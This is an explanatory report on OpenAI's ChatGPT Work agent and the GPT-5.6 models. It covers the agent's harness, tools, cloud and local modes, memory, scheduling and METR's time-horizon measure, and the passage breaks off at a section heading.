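# ChatGPT Work, the OpenAI agent launched with GPT-5.6

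## What OpenAI launched in July 2026

ChatGPT Work is an agent inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI released it on 9 July 2026, together with the GPT-5.6 models that ran it at launch. A user gives it a goal, such as a budget review or a campaign brief. It gathers material from the user's email, files and other apps, and returns a document, a spreadsheet, a set of slides or a small website. OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), that the agent can "stay with complex projects for hours" by breaking them into smaller steps.

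### The basic terms, in one office example

OpenAI advises new users to start with a task they already know well. Its first suggestion is a month-end budget variance, the gap between what a department planned to spend and what it spent. For example, a manager might ask why marketing went over budget in June and want the answer on two slides.

The program that reads this request is a language model. Its developers trained it on a very large amount of text, and it takes in text and produces more. It processes text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones, and OpenAI prices the use of its models by the token. On its own, a model can only write, so it can describe how to open a spreadsheet but can't open one.

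Tool calls get around this. In a tool call, the model writes the name of a piece of software and its inputs in a fixed format, such as a request to search Google Drive for "marketing budget June". A second program, the harness, runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another call to open the file, and the harness returns the figures. A few rounds later, a call runs a short script that subtracts planned from actual spending, line by line, and the results show that one trade fair accounts for most of the overrun. Another call searches the manager's email for the invoice, and the last few build the slides.

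An agent is a language model running in this loop. The model chooses an action, the harness carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses the next action. This repeats until the model judges that the goal is met or needs input from the user. The manager typed one request, but the model may have made dozens of calls. Each call builds on the ones before it, so if the first search returns last year's budget file, everything afterwards will be based on the wrong numbers, and the slides' appearance won't reveal the mistake.

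### The release of 9 July

OpenAI's case for ChatGPT Work began with Codex, its agent for writing software. OpenAI said that by July more than 5 million people were using Codex every week, more than 1 million of them for work outside software development. ChatGPT Work offers the same technology to those people, and to anyone else with an office job, in a form that doesn't look like a programming tool.

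The GPT-5.6 family has three models. Sol is the most capable, Terra is a middle option for everyday work, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. The number marks the generation, and the names mark capability levels that OpenAI plans to keep and update separately. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, the previous generation, at half the price. Sol came with a "max" setting, which gives it the most time to reason, and an "ultra" mode, which starts sub-agents to work on parts of the task in parallel.

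OpenAI had already opened a limited preview of these models on 26 June to a small group of organisations it called "trusted partners", who could use them in Codex and through its API (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). OpenAI had shown the US government its plans and the models' capabilities. It restricted the preview at the government's request and told the government who was taking part. The concern seems to have been cybersecurity. OpenAI called Sol its strongest model yet for cybersecurity, and said it was helping the administration develop a framework for a cyber executive order and a repeatable process for future releases. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" threshold of its own risk framework.

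OpenAI complied but objected to making the arrangement permanent, because it keeps new tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. The preview lasted 13 days. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, but gives no details of the changes. The request concerned the models, and ChatGPT Work, which ran on them, came out the day they became generally available.

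The other large change was to the desktop app. According to Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*, OpenAI had been working in public since March on a "super app" to combine ChatGPT, Codex and its web browser. The new app for Windows and Mac put Chat, Work and Codex in one place. In software terms it was the Codex app under a new name, so people who had Codex installed got it as an ordinary update, while users of the old ChatGPT app had to download it. OpenAI renamed the old app ChatGPT Classic and kept supplying it with new models and security fixes, but did not add Work.

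OpenAI also released some smaller features the same day. Sites, which builds and hosts small websites and web apps, entered public beta. A Plugin Directory replaced the older App Directory. A plugin is a package that connects the agent to an outside service such as Slack or Salesforce, teaches it a workflow, or both. Users could also set up Scheduled Tasks, which are saved instructions that run at a set time, repeatedly, or when a condition is met.

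### Chat, Work, Codex and the subscriptions

The names are easy to mix up. After seven weeks of changes to the product, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) called it "extraordinarily confusing and very powerful" in *Understanding ChatGPT Work*.

Chat is the familiar ChatGPT. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Work and Codex* recommends Chat for questions, searches and brainstorming, and Work for researching a topic, analysing information or producing a file. Willison found this guidance nearly useless, having used Chat for all of those jobs for years, and compared the features instead. In Work, the model can run code that reaches the open internet, operate a full web browser, return to files from earlier sessions, publish Sites and start sub-agents. In Chat it could do none of this. Willison's comparison is a better guide than OpenAI's because it shows that the difference is in the harness.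 Both tabs use the same family of models, but Work gives them far more tools. Work also has a separate usage allowance from Chat, which it shares with Codex, so a long job in Work leaves less for Codex.

OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman has confirmed that Chat and Work will merge by the end of 2026, according to *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* (Shlok, 2026), a study of the product from the outside. At the start of December, OpenAI's help page still described them as separate modes.

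Codex is harder to tell apart from Work, because Work runs on the Codex harness. How similar the two are depends on where a task runs (OpenAI calls each conversation in Work a task). In local mode, which only the desktop app offers, the agent works on the user's computer, with their files and programs. Willison thought this version felt like Codex "re-skinned to be less intimidating", and Shlok calls it essentially Codex with the programmers' displays removed. In cloud mode, the agent works on a computer that OpenAI hosts, so the task continues after the user closes their laptop, and they can follow it from a phone.

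The Decoder, a news site, concluded at launch that Work looked mostly like a rebranding of Codex for office work, since many of the features shown already existed. *ChatGPT Business* (2026), OpenAI's change log for one of its subscriptions, supports this for the desktop. Codex could operate Windows programs by 29 May, and on 2 June it gained Sites and plugins for fields including sales, data analysis, product design and investment banking. OpenAI was turning Codex into an office tool at least five weeks before it launched Work. The description fits cloud mode less well, because cloud mode gave individual subscribers with no interest in programming an agent with its own computer, which they could reach from a phone.

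ChatGPT Business and ChatGPT Enterprise are subscriptions that include Work, not agents themselves. Business is for teams and Enterprise is for larger organisations. Work is also available on Plus, an individual plan that costs $20 a month. The organisational plans add administrative controls. An Enterprise administrator can decide which employees may use Work, which services it may connect to, which actions it may take and how much it may spend.

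### The products that came before

Work draws on several earlier OpenAI agents, and most of what it does appeared first in one of them.

Operator, released in 2025, let a model use a web browser to click through sites, stay logged in and fill in forms. ChatGPT could already search the web and retrieve pages, but it could not interact with sites in these ways. ChatGPT agent, released the same year, added these abilities to ChatGPT and combined them with OpenAI's research tool, so one agent could both research a question and act on websites.

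OpenAI took Work's harness from Codex, also a 2025 product. Programming suits agents because the model can write code, run it, read the error message and try again, and Codex was developed around long loops of that kind. OpenAI later added plugins, browser use and control of desktop programs, so Codex had most of the tools an office agent needs by the time OpenAI built Work.

Atlas, which came out in October 2025, was a web browser with ChatGPT built in. It put the assistant next to whatever page the user was reading and replaced the usual search box with a chat field. Daring Fireball's *Thoughts, Observations, and Links Regarding ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), written by a daily ChatGPT user who tried the browser for a week, described it as "Chrome with a chat button bolted on". OpenAI announced on the day it launched Work that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026. The new desktop app has a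 built-in browser, and an extension puts ChatGPT in the sidebar of Google's Chrome. OpenAI says both build on what it learned from Atlas.

Workspace agents followed on 22 April 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) presented them as successors to GPTs, the custom chatbots that users could already make. A team describes a job it does often, and ChatGPT turns the description into an agent that everyone on the team can use in ChatGPT or Slack. One of OpenAI's examples pulls data every Friday, draws the charts and sends round a report. These agents ran on Codex in the cloud, worked to a schedule, and could ask permission before sending an email or editing a spreadsheet. They were already close to Work, but a workspace agent does a job defined in advance for a whole team, while Work takes whatever goal one person types into it. OpenAI also offered workspace agents only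 on its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Teachers plans.

ChatGPT's connections to outside services predate Work and have changed form several times. Shlok traces them from the first plugins in March 2023 to custom GPTs that November, "connectors" in June 2025, and "apps" late that year. Plugins then returned in Codex in March 2026. Scheduled Tasks date from January 2025. Work added an agent to run them, so a saved instruction could start a whole job that used tools.

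### Who got what

ChatGPT's plans for individuals are, from cheapest to most expensive, Free, Go ($8 a month), Plus and Pro. Its plans for organisations are Business, Enterprise and Edu. At launch, access to Work depended on the user's plan and device, according to the announcement and OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026).

| Plan | Desktop app | Web and mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | From 9 July | No access |
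| Plus and Business | From 9 July | Within days of 9 July |
| Pro | From 9 July | From 9 July |
| Enterprise and Edu | From 9 July, subject to administrators' settings | From 9 July, but off by default for the first two weeks |

At launch, tasks started on the web did not appear in the desktop app. An update on 16 July made cloud tasks visible on every device, while local tasks stayed on the user's computer.

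Paying users could choose which model to use in Work. By late August, Willison's options were Sol, Terra and Luna, each at six levels of reasoning effort, and GPT-5.5. It is less clear which model free accounts used. The announcement says only that GPT-5.6 powers Work. TechRepublic's *What Is Free on ChatGPT in 2026?* lists Sol's reasoning as a feature of paid plans, which would leave Terra or Luna for free accounts. In August, OpenAI made Luna the default model for Free and Go users, but only in Chat, and said that Work and Codex would stay the same.

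Sources also conflict on whether free users had Work at all. OpenAI's announcement says they did, in the desktop app. Willison wrote on 30 August that Work was open only to subscribers paying $20 a month or more, and that Free and Go users had no access. He said the restriction covered Work "in both flavors", cloud and local, so the conflict can't be explained by those users' lack of cloud mode.

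Most of the other evidence supports OpenAI's version. Axios and Engadget both reported at launch that free users could get Work through the desktop app. In August, Engadget's *ChatGPT*, a guide to the free plan, still described limited access to Work only in the desktop app, as did TechRepublic's guide of 13 August. The arrangement also makes sense because OpenAI's *Pricing* page from before the launch already listed limited use of Codex for free accounts, and local Work is nearly the same thing.

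OpenAI did not mention withdrawing access in the second half of August in its release notes up to 10 September. The wording on the help page, that Work is in the desktop app "when included for your plan and workspace", is vaguer than the announcement, but it predates August. John Gruber (2026), who writes the blog Daring Fireball, quoted it on 11 July, two days after OpenAI announced access for everyone. Willison, who says his article is about the cloud version, most likely applied that version's restriction to the desktop app by mistake, though OpenAI could have withdrawn access without announcing it. The help page still had the same wording in December, so free users would have had to open the app to find out whether they had access.

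According to OpenAI, as of December 2026 Work runs mainly on two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and some plans also offer GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra.

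## How ChatGPT Work carries out a task

In an example from OpenAI's documentation for ChatGPT Work, a salesperson has 20 minutes before a meeting with a customer, Solara Health, and needs one more slide. The salesperson asks Work to read the data room (a shared collection of documents about the customer) and the relevant Slack channel, then make the slide in the existing deck's template. The slide should have a chart of the deal's forecast annual recurring revenue (yearly subscription income) and a short summary of the most important account notes.

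The screen then shows "Worked for 2m 30s". The agent reports that it has read both sources, added the slide as number 8, matched the deck's style and saved the file. The salesperson has about 17 minutes left to check it.

The customer is probably fictional, and the timing may be too. In a second example on the same page, Work ranks steel subcontractors using a building model and procurement reports, also in exactly 2 minutes 30 seconds. The steel spreadsheet has the subtitle "Astra Runner FW26", which looks like a leftover from another demonstration. The Solara example shows what kind of job OpenAI has in mind, but it's weak evidence of speed.

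### From the request to the slide

OpenAI doesn't show what the agent did between the request and the result. *Introducing ChatGPT Work. A More Capable ChatGPT for Education*, an OpenAI newsletter for teachers and university staff, describes the process in general terms. The user defines a goal, and Work breaks it into steps and asks about anything missing. Work then carries out the steps the user approved, and the user can redirect it or approve important actions along the way. At the end it returns the files, along with open questions and decisions that still need a person. The Solara example has no visible plan or question, so Work probably skips that stage for short, clear requests.

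The table below reconstructs the whole job. "Shown" means the step appears in the Solara example, "documented" means OpenAI describes it for Work or GPT-5.6 in general, and "inferred" means it follows from how the parts work.

| Step | What the agent does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reads the request | Shown |
| Plan | Divides the job into smaller steps | Documented |
| Search | Finds the right documents and Slack channel through plugins | Inferred |
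| Read | Goes through the account history and latest feedback | Shown, in the agent's own report |
| Calculate | Runs code on the forecast figures to prepare the chart | Inferred |
| Build | Adds a slide that follows the deck's template | Shown |
| Check | Turns the slide into an image, looks for faults and corrects them | Documented |
| Deliver | Saves the deck and reports what it did | Shown |

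The agent can change its plan after each result, so it doesn't have to follow these steps in order. For example, according to the Solara deck, the customer's head of information security wants evidence about audits and data handling before approving the deal. If the latest Slack messages were about that demand, the agent might go back to the data room for the evidence and then rewrite the summary around it. A fixed script that read the documents first and Slack second wouldn't return to the documents.

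The checking step uses the same loop. A slide file is a set of instructions for drawing a slide, so text that runs off the edge can look normal in the file. According to OpenAI's launch page for the models, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), GPT-5.6 can inspect the rendered result as well as the underlying code, and fix what looks wrong. It can also work out a deck's layouts, fonts, spacing and colours from the existing slides, including the rules in the Slide Master, the hidden template behind a PowerPoint deck. In a single example chosen by OpenAI, GPT-5.5 updated the numbers on a slide but left out parts of the master design, while GPT-5.6 followed it more closely.

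The product does include the tools for this kind of check. Willison found 1.7 GB of supporting software in the desktop app's files on a Mac, including the free office suite LibreOffice and the PDF toolkit Poppler. LibreOffice can convert a PowerPoint deck to a PDF, and Poppler can turn each page into an image for the model to look at.

### The harness and its tools

Work gets its loop, sub-agents and browser use from the Codex harness. OpenAI doesn't publish Work's system prompt (the standing instructions the model reads before the user's request) or its tool descriptions. Much of what is publicly known about how Work runs comes from Shlok and Willison, who had the agent examine its own environment.

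Willison asked Work to build a website listing all its tools. The site listed 223, including 6 from Willison's own servers. Only one dealt with the web, and it could search, open pages and click links, but nothing in it explained how Work ran a full browser. Willison suspected something was missing and asked for copies of Work's skills as well. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with templates or scripts, that teaches the agent how to do a particular job. There were 44, and one called control-browser explained how Work ran the browser.

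This method isn't fully reliable, because a model can misreport its own instructions and its first answer can be incomplete, as happened with the browser. But the skills contain exact commands, which would be hard to make up and easy to test. Some skills are for making Word documents, spreadsheets, PDFs, images, dashboards and Sites, and another helps the agent answer questions about OpenAI's products.

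### The cloud machine

Shlok found that in cloud mode, each task runs on a microVM, a small virtual machine that shares physical hardware with others but is isolated from them. At the end of July, Pro accounts got 8 processors, 20 GB of memory and a 64 GB disk, while Plus accounts got 14 GB of memory. That is about as much as a good laptop has, which lets the agent analyse large files or test software.

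Each task gets a working folder, where the agent can create files, install software, write scripts and keep databases. In the Solara job, it would probably keep its copy of the deck and the chart data there. If the salesperson asked for a different chart the next day, the agent would find the files as it left them.

The machine itself doesn't have to last that long, because OpenAI copies the workspace to permanent storage and restores it onto a new microVM when needed. By the end of August, Willison had 171 working folders. When one running task changed a file, the change was immediately visible to the others. But programs stayed separate, so one task couldn't connect to a web server running on another task's machine.

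Willison thought the most exciting feature was that code on this machine can reach the internet. Users can restrict access to a list of approved sites, but by default the code appeared to be able to reach any site. In one test, he asked for the exact boundary of a local service district in California. Work downloaded and combined files from government sources and returned the boundary as map data. Someone using Chat would have had to find and upload those files first.

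### The hosted browser

The browser runs on a different computer from the agent's code. Shlok describes it as a separately hosted copy of Chrome, which the agent controls through tool calls. The agent can read a page, click, type, scroll, take screenshots, manage tabs, and move files between the browser and its own machine. Users can replay a timeline of what the browser did. On the web and desktop, they can also take control of the browser and hand it back, but at the end of July this didn't yet work on phones.

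The control-browser skill instructs the agent to read the full browser documentation before doing anything else, and then to control the browser by writing short JavaScript programs. When Willison asked for the headings on a web page, the agent wrote a program that found every heading and returned its level, text and identifier.

According to OpenAI's help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, Work may use a connected app instead of a browser when the app can do the job directly. To track a parcel, for example, it can get the order details from a connected email account and then open the courier's public tracking page. In the Solara job, it would most likely read Slack through a plugin, which returns the messages as text, instead of scrolling through Slack's website.

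### Plugins

A plugin can contain apps, skills or both. An app gives the agent specific operations in an outside service, such as searching messages or sending an email. OpenAI says in its tutorials that plugins give ChatGPT new things it can do, and "skills save how you want those things done". In organisations, a plugin can also include a template for connecting to a private internal system.

Shlok counted more than 1,000 plugins in the directory three weeks after launch and divided them into three groups. Some connect to a single outside service. Others add basic abilities, such as making spreadsheets or operating a computer. The rest are for particular jobs. The Sales plugin, for example, has 20 skills, including one for analysing signs that a customer might buy more, and works across 29 apps. The agent could use it to follow an established method for reviewing the Solara account, whereas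 with just the Slack plugin it would get the messages and have to decide for itself what mattered.

OpenAI's *Creating and editing documents, spreadsheets, and presentations with ChatGPT Work* distinguishes a reference file, which is an example to follow once, from a template, which stores the example with instructions for reuse. The Solara deck is a reference file. A sales team that makes the same slide before every meeting would do better with a template, which an administrator can publish to colleagues as a plugin.

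### Sub-agents and the "ultra" setting

A single agent has to work in sequence, reading the data room and then Slack. With sub-agents, Work can read both at once. The lead agent gives each sub-agent part of the task, waits for the results and combines them. Willison found that the sub-agents could run on any of the three GPT-5.6 models, so a lead agent on Sol could assign routine reading to the cheaper Luna.

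The "ultra" setting makes more use of this. It runs four agents in parallel by default, which uses more tokens but can give better results in less time. OpenAI reported these scores for Sol with and without it:

| Test | Sol | Sol with ultra |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (finding information on the web) | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| SEC-Bench Pro (demonstrating software vulnerabilities) | 71.2% | 74.3% |

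These gains are fairly small, about 2 to 3 percentage points. OpenAI published no ultra scores for its tests of professional work, such as finance and management consulting, so there is little evidence that extra agents produce better reports or slide decks.

In its developer documentation, OpenAI recommends a feature similar to sub-agents for complex tasks that "divide cleanly into independent workstreams". Comparing 40 suppliers fits that description because each supplier can be researched separately. Making a single slide can't be divided as cleanly, since the chart and the summary have to agree and fit on the same page. The Solara example used Sol at "Extra High", a level of reasoning effort below ultra, and shows no sign of sub-agents.

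At launch, only Pro and Enterprise users could choose ultra in Work, although Plus users had it in Codex. Free and Go users got Terra in Work and couldn't choose another model.

### Programs that handle tool results

In the basic agent loop, the harness adds every tool result to the text the model reads. This gets expensive when the results are large. Suppose the forecast for Solara comes from a table of 2,000 deals, at about 50 tokens a row. The model would read 100,000 tokens, which would cost a developer about 50 cents at Sol's launch price of $5 per million. The table would stay in the text for every later step, even though the chart needs only a few totals.

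GPT-5.6 can avoid this by writing a program that calls the tools itself. The program receives the results, processes them, and passes on only what the model needs. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, a guide for developers, demonstrates this with a question about whether a shop has enough stock of a product:

1. The model writes a short JavaScript program that requests the stock level and the demand at the same time.
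2. The program pauses while the developer's software looks up the figures, which are 42 units in stock and 31 on order.
3. The program calculates the shortage as the larger of 31 − 42 and 0, which is 0.
4. The program returns one small record with the product code, the two figures and the shortage, and the model writes its answer from that.

This saves almost nothing with two numbers, but the program would be about as short for thousands of products, and the model would still read only the final result. On launch day, Willison thought this approach could help let these tools join small commands together, as programmers have long done in a terminal.

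OpenAI runs each program in a new, isolated environment with no internet access and no general file storage. The program can affect the outside world only through the tools the developer has enabled, and it keeps nothing in memory for the next program.

OpenAI recommends this method when the steps are predictable and code can filter, combine or rank the results. It recommends ordinary tool calls when the model has to interpret each result before choosing the next step, when an action needs approval, or when the answer has to keep its citations. In the Solara job, a program can add up the forecast, but the model has to read the Slack messages because deciding which complaint matters most depends on what they mean.

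Hiding results from the model can leave errors undetected. If the program leaves out deals with a missing date, the total will be too low, and the rows that would have revealed the problem won't reach the model. OpenAI advises developers to have programs return the evidence behind an answer, as the stock example does, and to compare both methods on the same tasks before relying on the new one.

The guide covers OpenAI's API, and OpenAI doesn't say whether Work uses the same system. Work applies the same idea at least in its browser, since Willison's program for extracting headings returned only a list of the page's headings.

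### Cloud mode and local mode

Most of this description is of cloud mode. Local mode changes what the agent can reach and when it can run.

| | Cloud mode | Local mode |
|---|---|---|
| Where users can start a task | Web, phone or desktop app | Desktop app |
| Files | Uploads, the ChatGPT Library and connected services | Connected services and folders on the computer |
| Programs | Software on the hosted machine | The user's own desktop programs |
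| Browser | Hosted Chrome | A browser on the user's computer |
| When the computer is off | The task continues | The task can't continue |
| Where the conversation appears | On all the user's devices | On that computer |

If Solara's data room is on Google Drive, the salesperson can start the task in the cloud, close the laptop, walk to the meeting and check the slide on a phone. If the data room is a folder on the laptop, local mode can read it directly, but the laptop has to stay on. Files the agent has already saved there remain on the disk, but they don't automatically appear on the phone. Chico State's *ChatGPT Work*, a support page the California university published in September, describes the same difference between cloud and local mode.

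Local mode can be better for large files. The consultancy guide *What Is ChatGPT Work?* describes five data files with hundreds of thousands of rows. The web version rejected the upload, but the desktop app read the files directly from disk. The guide's author therefore uses local mode almost all the time.

The GPT-5.6 models run on OpenAI's servers in both modes, so even when a task runs locally, the agent has to send them any content they need to process. OpenAI also warns on its help page that it may store messages and task context from local tasks in the cloud.

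### What passes from one task to the next

An agent that started from nothing each time would need the user to explain the Solara account again for every slide. Work carries some information over, but mostly through services that ChatGPT manages, even though its tasks share a disk. Shlok identified four of these:

- **Summaries.** By default, a new task starts with a compressed list of recent tasks. Each entry has a date, a title, a short version of the request and the names of any files.
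- **Personal Context.** The agent can use this tool to search the user's earlier conversations in both Chat and Work. It returns relevant excerpts, because the full transcripts aren't on the agent's machine.
- **The Library.** ChatGPT keeps the user's files here. It saves uploads automatically, and saves the agent's own files when the user asks or when the agent decides that they are worth keeping.
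- **Memory.** ChatGPT maintains a profile of the user and gives it to the agent at the start of a task. The agent can read the profile but can't change it.

A task that starts inside a project also receives the project's instructions, summaries of related conversations and copies of its files.

Shlok contrasts this with OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computer, such as a laptop they leave on. OpenClaw can write notes for itself and read them in every later conversation. Work can keep notes in a task's folder, but other tasks won't load them by default. Work can look through another task's folder if the user tells it to, but the folders have meaningless names, and OpenAI doesn't say how long it keeps them.

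Shlok guesses that OpenAI had several reasons for this design. ChatGPT already had a Library and a memory system, and rebuilding them would have been a lot of work. An agent with unrestricted access to every file and conversation would also be less safe, and OpenAI would find it harder to control features such as sharing and syncing. The restriction on memory clearly benefits users because the agent can't add a wrong fact about Solara to the notes that it reads in every later task. However, it also can't record a useful lesson there.

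#### The stale-file case

When a user uploads a file, Work keeps one copy in the task's working folder and another in the Library. Shlok found that the two don't stay in sync. With the Solara deck, this could cause the following problem:

1. On Monday, the salesperson uploads the deck to task A, which now has its own copy. A second copy goes into the Library.
2. On Tuesday, in task B, the salesperson changes the price on slide 5 and saves the new version to the Library.
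3. On Wednesday, the salesperson goes back to task A and asks for a new slide. The agent opens the copy in its own folder, which is still Monday's version.
4. The finished deck has the new slide and the old price.

Each task has done what the user asked, and nothing in the result looks obviously wrong. Even if the new slide is perfect, a salesperson who checked only that slide would miss the wrong price elsewhere and take it into the meeting.

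The shared disk that Willison found lets tasks see each other's changes to the same file, but it doesn't prevent this problem, because here there are two separate files and task B changed only one of them. The safest approach is to attach the latest version again, or tell the agent to fetch it from the Library before it starts. Working directly on a Google Slides deck should also help, because the tasks can then all edit one original. As of about 1 November, OpenAI's help page on files didn't mention syncing between the two copies, so the problem may still exist.

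### Other limits, and what OpenAI has fixed

OpenAI made cloud tasks visible on every device and expanded what the hosted browser could do. OpenAI's July instructions limited the browser to public pages, with no signing in and no payments. By the end of that month, Shlok had signed in to Google through it. But in late August, John Voorhees of the website MacStories called getting past the login screen "still too frustrating" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

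Some websites reject the hosted browser. Shlok got a message from Amazon's US site that the browser was an unsupported "session or client", and Google Photos repeatedly timed out when Work tried to copy a shared album. Both jobs worked in local mode, which is the practical way round such blocks. The likely cause is that the hosted browser connects from a data centre, which many websites treat as a sign of automated traffic. This is hard for OpenAI to fix alone, because website operators decide which visitors to let in. If the user allows it, Work can try a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors, but its instructions forbid it to disguise itself or keep trying.

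Work also doesn't always use the best tool available. OpenAI said at launch that ChatGPT could suggest relevant plugins during a conversation. Shlok tested this by asking for flights and hotels without any travel plugins installed. The plugin directory had several, but Work searched the web instead and didn't mention them. It didn't offer the Expedia plugin even when Shlok named Expedia in the request. A plugin might have used fewer tokens and let Shlok book the trip directly. OpenAI hasn't announced a fix in its help pages on Work, so users may need to check the directory themselves before starting a job that depends on an outside service.

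Shlok also couldn't move a task from local mode to the cloud after starting it. OpenAI's help page from the end of October explains how to reach desktop Codex conversations from a phone, but not how to transfer a local Work task. A salesperson who starts the Solara slide in local mode and then has to close the laptop and leave would need to start again in the cloud.

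## What it means for an agent to work for hours

In 2025, Ars Technica tested Agent Mode, the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser, and complained that its tasks tended to stop after a few minutes. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) recalls the complaint and reports that OpenAI says it has solved the problem with ChatGPT Work, which can stay with a project for hours. "Hours" could refer to any of these:

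- Running time, which is how long the agent takes from the request to the result.
- Unattended time, which is how long it can go on without needing anything from the user.
- Resumed work, where the agent comes back to a project over several days.
- Human time, which is how long a skilled person would need for the same job.

OpenAI's own examples give quite different answers depending on which of these one looks at. The entries marked "perhaps" are rough guesses.

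| Example | Running time | Unattended time | Resumed over days | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solara Health slide | 2 min 30 s | 2 min 30 s | No | Perhaps an hour |
| Ranking of steel subcontractors | 2 min 30 s | 2 min 30 s | No | Perhaps half a day |
| OpenAI's month-end close and forecast | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Days |
| OpenAI's proof of concept for a customer | Under 24 hours | Interrupted by colleagues' work | Not stated | Weeks, probably including waiting |
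| Dashboard refresh every Friday | Not stated | Probably the whole run | Yes | Not stated |

If the timings in the documentation are real, the steel ranking would take a person hours, but the agent finished it within a few minutes.

The two internal examples come from OpenAI's launch announcement, and neither describes an agent running alone for hours. In finance, Work helped teams find data, reconcile it and make slides, which cut the job from days to hours. In sales, it passed a request to a solutions architect and worked with the technical team, so much of the time saved may have come from less waiting between people. Nathan Bolt of Virgin Atlantic says on OpenAI's product page that a competitor analysis that normally took weeks "now takes hours". All three are testimonials chosen by OpenAI, and none separates the agent's working time from the staff's.

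OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a later model, has better evidence on running time. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes per task, a time estimated by simulation. So runs of more than an hour are plausible for Sol. But GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes. A long running time is mostly a drawback, since a user who wants a budget review would rather have it sooner.

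How long Work runs unattended depends on the user as well as the agent, because OpenAI designed it to stop for questions and approvals. Suppose a manager starts a three-hour job at noon and goes into a meeting. At 12:10 the agent asks which of two budget files is the right one, and the manager doesn't see the question until 2:00. The job finishes at 4:50. It took almost five hours, including three hours of running time, and the agent ran for only ten minutes before it needed help.

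### Scheduled Tasks

Resumed work doesn't need a long run. In cloud mode, Work restores a task's files when the user comes back to it, so a project can last a week even if the agent is active for only a few minutes a day. Scheduled Tasks also spread work over many short runs, but the user doesn't have to come back to start each one. A dashboard refresh that takes ten minutes every Friday adds up to 8 hours 40 minutes over a year.

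Shlok found two kinds of Scheduled Task. A standalone one starts from the same saved instruction every time and puts each result in a new task, which suits a daily briefing or a weekly job search. The other kind uses a signal called a "heartbeat" to resume an existing conversation with its context intact, so the agent can keep checking on a long operation or continue a review. At the end of July, heartbeats worked in the desktop app but not in Work on the web.

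A fresh run of a weekly sales review may not have last week's findings, so it may report the same problem as new. A reawakened run has last week's review, including any mistakes in it. It may also use an old copy of an uploaded file, because Work doesn't sync its copies.

Either kind can start at an exact time, at a vaguer one such as "in the morning", or when something the agent is watching changes. In June, before Work came out, OpenAI said that Scheduled Tasks could run at most once an hour and that it might pause tasks left unattended for a long time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT推出全新定时任务功能，今日起逐步推送* (2026), a Chinese news report. An hourly check is fine for a weekly report, but a task that runs at 9:00 and 10:00 will miss a fare that drops at 9:05 and goes back up at 9:50.

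In late August, OpenAI began letting paying users set a prompt to run when something happens in Gmail, Slack or GitHub, and gave free users scheduling for the first time, Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Free accounts can now access ChatGPT's upgraded task scheduling tool*. For example, an email from the boss asking about a late project could start a run that drafts a reply. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *9亿人免费用，GPT私人秘书来了* (2026), adds that one Scheduled Task can't combine a timetable with an event, so someone who wants both a Friday summary and an immediate alert has to set up two.

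OpenAI recommends cloud mode for scheduled tasks that involve research or checking websites, because the user's computer doesn't have to stay awake.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known attempt to measure human time comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its "time horizon" is a measure of how difficult a task an agent can manage, with difficulty expressed as the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

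1. METR collects well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically.
2. It pays skilled people to do most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest it uses estimates.
3. It runs the agent six times on each task.
4. It fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
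5. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half.

In symbols, with *t* for the human time, *h* for the 50% horizon and *s* for the slope of the curve:

```
P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × log2(h / t)))
```

The logarithm means that the curve depends on doublings. Going from one hour to two is the same distance as going from 10 hours to 20. With an illustrative slope of 0.6 per doubling, the predictions look like this:

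| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 77% |
| Half the horizon | 65% |
| The horizon | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 35% |
| Four times the horizon | 23% |

On this curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about two hours. Most office workers would want a colleague to succeed more often than that, so the 50% horizon overstates how long a task they can safely hand over. METR also reports 80% horizons, but not 99% horizons, because measuring those would require many more tasks, including very short ones.

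The horizon does not directly measure running time. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look things up less. Running time can also exceed the horizon. Anthropic said its 2025 model Claude Opus 4 had worked for more than seven hours, while METR put the model's 50% horizon at about 1 hour 20 minutes.

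The horizon also doesn't cover every kind of long job. METR counts only work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks. Many of Work's showcase jobs can be split this way. Zapier, for example, used it to build a system for reviewing thousands of sales leads each month. Reviewing them all might take a person weeks, but each lead could take only a few minutes, so Work can be very useful there without having a long horizon.

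METR's human times are also for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, not an employee who already knows where everything is. Its tasks come with clear instructions and success criteria. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and worse again when people judged the whole result instead of using an automatic score.

#### How solid the numbers are

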